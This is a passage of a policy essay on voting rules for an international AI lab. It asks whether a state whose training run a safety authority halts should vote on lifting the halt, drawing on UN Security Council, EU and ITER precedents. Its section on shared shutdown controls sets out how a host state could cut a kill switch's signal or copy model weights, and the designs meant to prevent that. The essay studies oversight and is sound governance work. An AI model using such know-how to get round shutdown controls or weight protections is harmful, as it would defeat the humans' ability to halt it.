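A state excluded from the vote should still be able to speak, because its engineers may know the halted system better than anyone and the other eight states need their evidence. Similarly, the Chemical Weapons Convention's article *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* excludes the requesting and inspected states from a decision to stop an inspection but allows them to take part in the later review.

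### Allies, and rivals who gain from the stoppage

An ally of the state whose project is halted may be almost as biased as that state. The UN Security Council has a similar problem. Its members must abstain from some votes on disputes to which they are parties, and they have debated whether a state that gives a party substantial diplomatic, political and military support is also a party, according to *In Hindsight* (2014) by the organisation Security Council Report.

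In November 2024 Russia vetoed a draft UN Security Council resolution, supported by the other 14 members, that called for an end to the fighting in Sudan. *The Judge Who Armed the War* (Bhattacharjee, 2026) argues that Russia should have abstained because its material involvement made it a party to the conflict.

A contract to supply the halted project would be a clear enough connection to justify excluding a member from the vote, but friendship with the halted state would not be, since most members of a lab are presumably on good terms. Poland and Hungary's pact shows that an ally's vote can matter as much as the accused state's own, but setting a threshold that several allies can't reach together is a safer protection than debating which members are friends.

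A rival has the opposite bias. If its own project is waiting for the computing time that the halt has freed, it has a reason to vote against the override even if it knows the halt is a mistake. A treaty could exclude both the state whose project is halted and its rival, leaving seven voters. The next table gives the number of votes an override would then need.

| Rule | Both vote | Only the concerned state excluded | Both excluded |
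|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Two thirds | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Three quarters | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Unanimity | Impossible | Impossible | 7 |

Under the first three rules, excluding both the state whose project is halted and its rival has the same result as excluding neither, because one certain yes and one certain no cancel out. Excluding both is useful mainly under unanimity, where it removes the rival's veto. Excluding only the state whose project is halted is stricter, and may be too strict if the rival is certain to vote no.

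It would also be hard to decide which member is the rival. A chemical weapons inspection is requested by a known state, but a lab's safety authority orders halts on its own. If the governments that want an override could label an opponent a rival, they could exclude from the vote the one member whose experts had found a real flaw. A narrower rule would exclude a member only if it had formally asked for the halt or had a registered claim on computing time freed by the halt. However, a government with a genuine warning might then avoid asking for a halt so that it could keep its vote.

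India and Pakistan are the best example of both parties to a dispute abstaining. Each abstained on the Security Council resolutions about their dispute, India during its 1950–51 term and Pakistan during its 1952–53 term. The terms did not overlap, so Pakistan abstained when India was no longer on the Council to reciprocate. Security Council Report calls the case unique.

### An abstention duty that faded

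Article 27(3) of the UN Charter provides that, in decisions on the peaceful settlement of disputes, "a party to a dispute shall abstain from voting" (quoted in the handbook The Procedure of the UN Security Council). This duty applies to both permanent and temporary members, but not to decisions on coercive measures such as sanctions.

The number of votes needed does not fall when a party abstains. A UN Security Council resolution needs nine votes from the 15 members, and needed seven of 11 before the Council grew in 1965, according to the United Nations. This rule resembles the base of nine in the model council. Abstaining has the same effect on the count as voting no for a temporary member, but a permanent member that abstains gives up the chance to veto the resolution.

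Members observed the duty to abstain at first. Security Council Report (2026) counts eight cases of compliance between 1946 and 1951, and cites a scholar who found 16 breaches between 1952 and 1990. Argentina was the last to give the rule as its reason for not voting, in June 1960, when the Council discussed Israel's seizure of the Nazi fugitive Adolf Eichmann on Argentine territory. Britain didn't take part in a vote on Southern Rhodesia in 1980, but it didn't mention Article 27(3).

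In March 2014 Russia vetoed a draft UN Security Council resolution declaring that the coming referendum in Crimea could have no validity. The draft urged the parties to settle "this dispute" through dialogue, which made it a decision covered by the duty to abstain, according to *Vote on Ukraine/Crimea in context of Article 27(3)* (Sievers and Daws, 2017). No Council member said at the meeting that Russia had to abstain.

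The rule itself helps explain the silence, because a member has to raise the issue before the vote and the Charter doesn't define a party to a dispute. In 1946 the Council's president ruled that Britain and France had a dispute with Syria and Lebanon. Britain and France objected to the ruling but abstained anyway, and members later seemed keen to avoid such rulings. Security Council Report suggests that the other permanent members may also have kept quiet about Crimea because they did not want anyone to question their own votes in future.

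Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, more governments have complained. After Russia's first veto, Norway, then on the Council, said Russia should have abstained. At a debate in November 2025, nine countries called for Council members to respect the abstention rule, but none of the nine was on the Council. On 27 March 2026, Liechtenstein and 13 other states circulated a draft General Assembly resolution that would define "party to a dispute", according to Security Council Report's *April 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). Such a resolution could add political pressure but would not bind the Council.

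Governments in a joint lab would have the same reason to stay silent. Each expects the safety authority to halt one of its own projects some day, and insisting on another government's exclusion makes its own exclusion more likely. The treaty should therefore make exclusion automatic, rather than relying on the state concerned to abstain or on its partners to object. It could instruct the council's secretary not to count the vote of the state named in the project's approval. Article 354 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* comes closer to this than the Charter, because it bars the accused state from voting and leaves it out when calculating the required majority.

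If members still dispute which state the halt concerns, the secretary could record the result with and without the contested vote. Often the outcome would be the same. If it weren't, the halt could stay in place while an arbitrator from outside the lab took a few days at most to settle the dispute.

### The 52% proposal without the US

Excluding one of nine equal votes changes the count by at most one. In Forethought's plan, which allocates votes by equity, excluding the US removes more than half of the votes. The two-thirds threshold would then have to be calculated from a total that leaves out US equity. Otherwise the others could never reach it, because the US holds more than a third under every reading of the draft.

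The outcome then depends on whether the 10% reserved for countries in good standing and the 23% for sale carry votes. The 23% carries votes only if countries buy it.

| Shares that vote besides the eight founders' 15% | Total without the US | Two thirds of it | Power of the eight founders together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reserved 10% and all of the 23% | 48% | 32% | Can neither lift nor block |
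| All of the 23% | 38% | 25.3% | Can only block |
| The reserved 10% | 25% | 16.7% | Can only block |
| None | 15% | 10% | Can lift or block |

In the first row, newcomers and countries in good standing together hold 33%, so they could lift a halt even if every founder objected. Forethought's additional condition, that two thirds of the founding members agree, would prevent this. With the US excluded, six of the eight other founders must agree. If the US could vote and voted to lift the halt, only five of them would need to.

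Any three of those eight could then keep a halt in place. Three founding governments with average stakes together hold 5.6% of the equity, so they could stop work in which the US had invested more than half. Congress would probably reject a treaty on those terms.

A compromise is to exclude the US only from the count of founders. Its equity would still count towards the two thirds of votes, but the US would need at least six partners instead of five. This is a small concession for the US, and it stops the largest owner from counting as one of the founders meant to check it.

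### What an excluded state can do anyway

The most serious objection to exclusion is that the excluded state may control the site, the electricity and most of the money. If it hosts the datacentre, it can restart the project without a vote, or leave the lab and keep the machines. Exclusion may give it more reason to do either.

If a halted project is worth €10 billion to its host, the host gains that much by restarting it after losing a vote, minus any penalties its partners can impose. The host has the same incentive to restart whether or not it was allowed to vote, but excluding it makes defeats more common. In the jury calculation with a two-thirds rule, the council refuses to lift 19% of mistaken halts if the host votes and 45% if it doesn't. The host is most likely to feel wronged in those cases, and if excluded, it would also have had no vote.

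The partners' ability to punish the host depends on what the host still needs from them. The founding members Forethought proposes include the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany because of their place in the semiconductor supply chain, and these countries could refuse to supply chips or the machines that make them. That would hurt a host planning its next datacentre but would do little to stop a training run on chips already installed.

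Formal punishment also needs a vote. Forethought's draft forbids members to train models above a certain size without the project's approval, but enforcing this takes two thirds of the votes. If the US restarted a halted run, it could block any enforcement against itself. As in Article 7, the accused state would vote no, and excluding it from the enforcement vote would matter far more than excluding it from the vote on the halt. The US might also accept this exclusion more readily, since it would lose its vote only after breaking the rules.

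### Shared shutdown controls

Forethought proposes to guard against a host taking over by sharing physical control through the founders' kill switches and the divided model weights.

If a kill switch works by sending a stop signal, the host can defeat it by cutting the cable. A better design would make the chips stop unless they regularly received fresh permission from the partners, so that cutting the cable would end the run. The host's engineers would still have physical access to the chips and might eventually find a way around the control. But a delay of a few weeks would give the other members time to respond, and tampering would be hard to pass off as a misunderstanding.

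Splitting the weights protects a stored model better than a running one. The weights must be usable while the model runs, so a host planning to defect could copy them before the halt. The safety authority would need to lock the weights at the moment it ordered a halt, and the lab would need to watch for copying long before that.

The controls on the model's weights also have to match the voting rule. In Forethought's plan, two thirds of the nine founders, counting the US, can unlock the weights. If the treaty excluded the US from the override vote and required six of the other eight founders, five of them could not lift a halt, but together with the US they would hold enough parts of the key to unlock the weights. The treaty should make the excluded state's part unusable until an override passes.

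With these changes, shared controls remove much of the objection, at least for a halted model whose weights the host has not copied. They can't stop a rich host from training another model on its own machines or leaving the lab. An exclusion rule is therefore safest where no member could continue alone, for instance because the datacentres are spread over several countries and no single country has enough computing power for a frontier training run.

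### A halt that the members of ITER could not lift

Host states can also stop projects. ITER is building its fusion reactor in southern France and needs the French nuclear regulator's approval at set stages called hold points. One came before assembly of the tokamak, the ring-shaped machine in which fusion will take place.

In February 2021, ITER asked to begin assembly. The regulator, ASN (2022), refused in a letter of 25 January 2022. ITER's radiation maps did not show that workers would be safe, and the design of the shielding was unfinished. Heavier shielding would add to the load on the concrete slab under the machine, and ITER's model of the building did not include the latest weights or the fact that the slab had come away from some of its earthquake supports. The first two sections of the vacuum vessel also had the wrong dimensions in places. ASN asked for a new file with a final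 design, and recommended that ITER first hold a thorough design review with outside experts.

ITER's members could not vote to lift the hold on tokamak assembly. Perrier (2022), writing as ITER's head of safety, explains in *Tokamak assembly hold point* that a hold point ends only when ITER has proved its case and the regulator approves. The hold covered welding the first two sections together, which ITER considers irreversible, but not preparing further parts. Perrier said it had not yet affected the schedule.

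Later events support at least some of ASN's concerns. According to ASN, ITER lowered the first section into the pit in May 2022 and removed it in 2023 for repairs. ITER (2026) announced that by July 2026 it had installed six of the nine sections in a series of lifts that began in April 2025. The regulator has also shown some flexibility. *ITER vacuum vessel exempted from fission-based regulation* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that ASN's successor agreed in April 2026 to exempt the vacuum vessel from French and European rules on pressure equipment.

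France benefits from hosting ITER, yet its nuclear regulator, ASN, stopped the work. A host government's interest in a project therefore doesn't determine how its safety officials will act, provided they are independent enough. ASN's letter also listed the defects and described the file ITER would need to submit to reopen the case, so the halt could be lifted without a vote.

A regulator like ASN in a country hosting an AI datacentre could keep a project halted after the lab's council had voted to restart it. This would be a valuable second check on a frivolous override, but it would also give the host a veto that isn't in the treaty, which a less scrupulous government could use to extract concessions. The treaty could require the host to publish technical reasons for any stop it imposes, as ASN did, and to state what evidence would lead it to lift the stop.

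ITER is less informative about a host that wants to restart a halted project. The members' agencies make parts of the machine, so France, the host, could not easily finish it alone. By contrast, a datacentre that already has its chips needs little more than electricity and staff, and the host can supply both.
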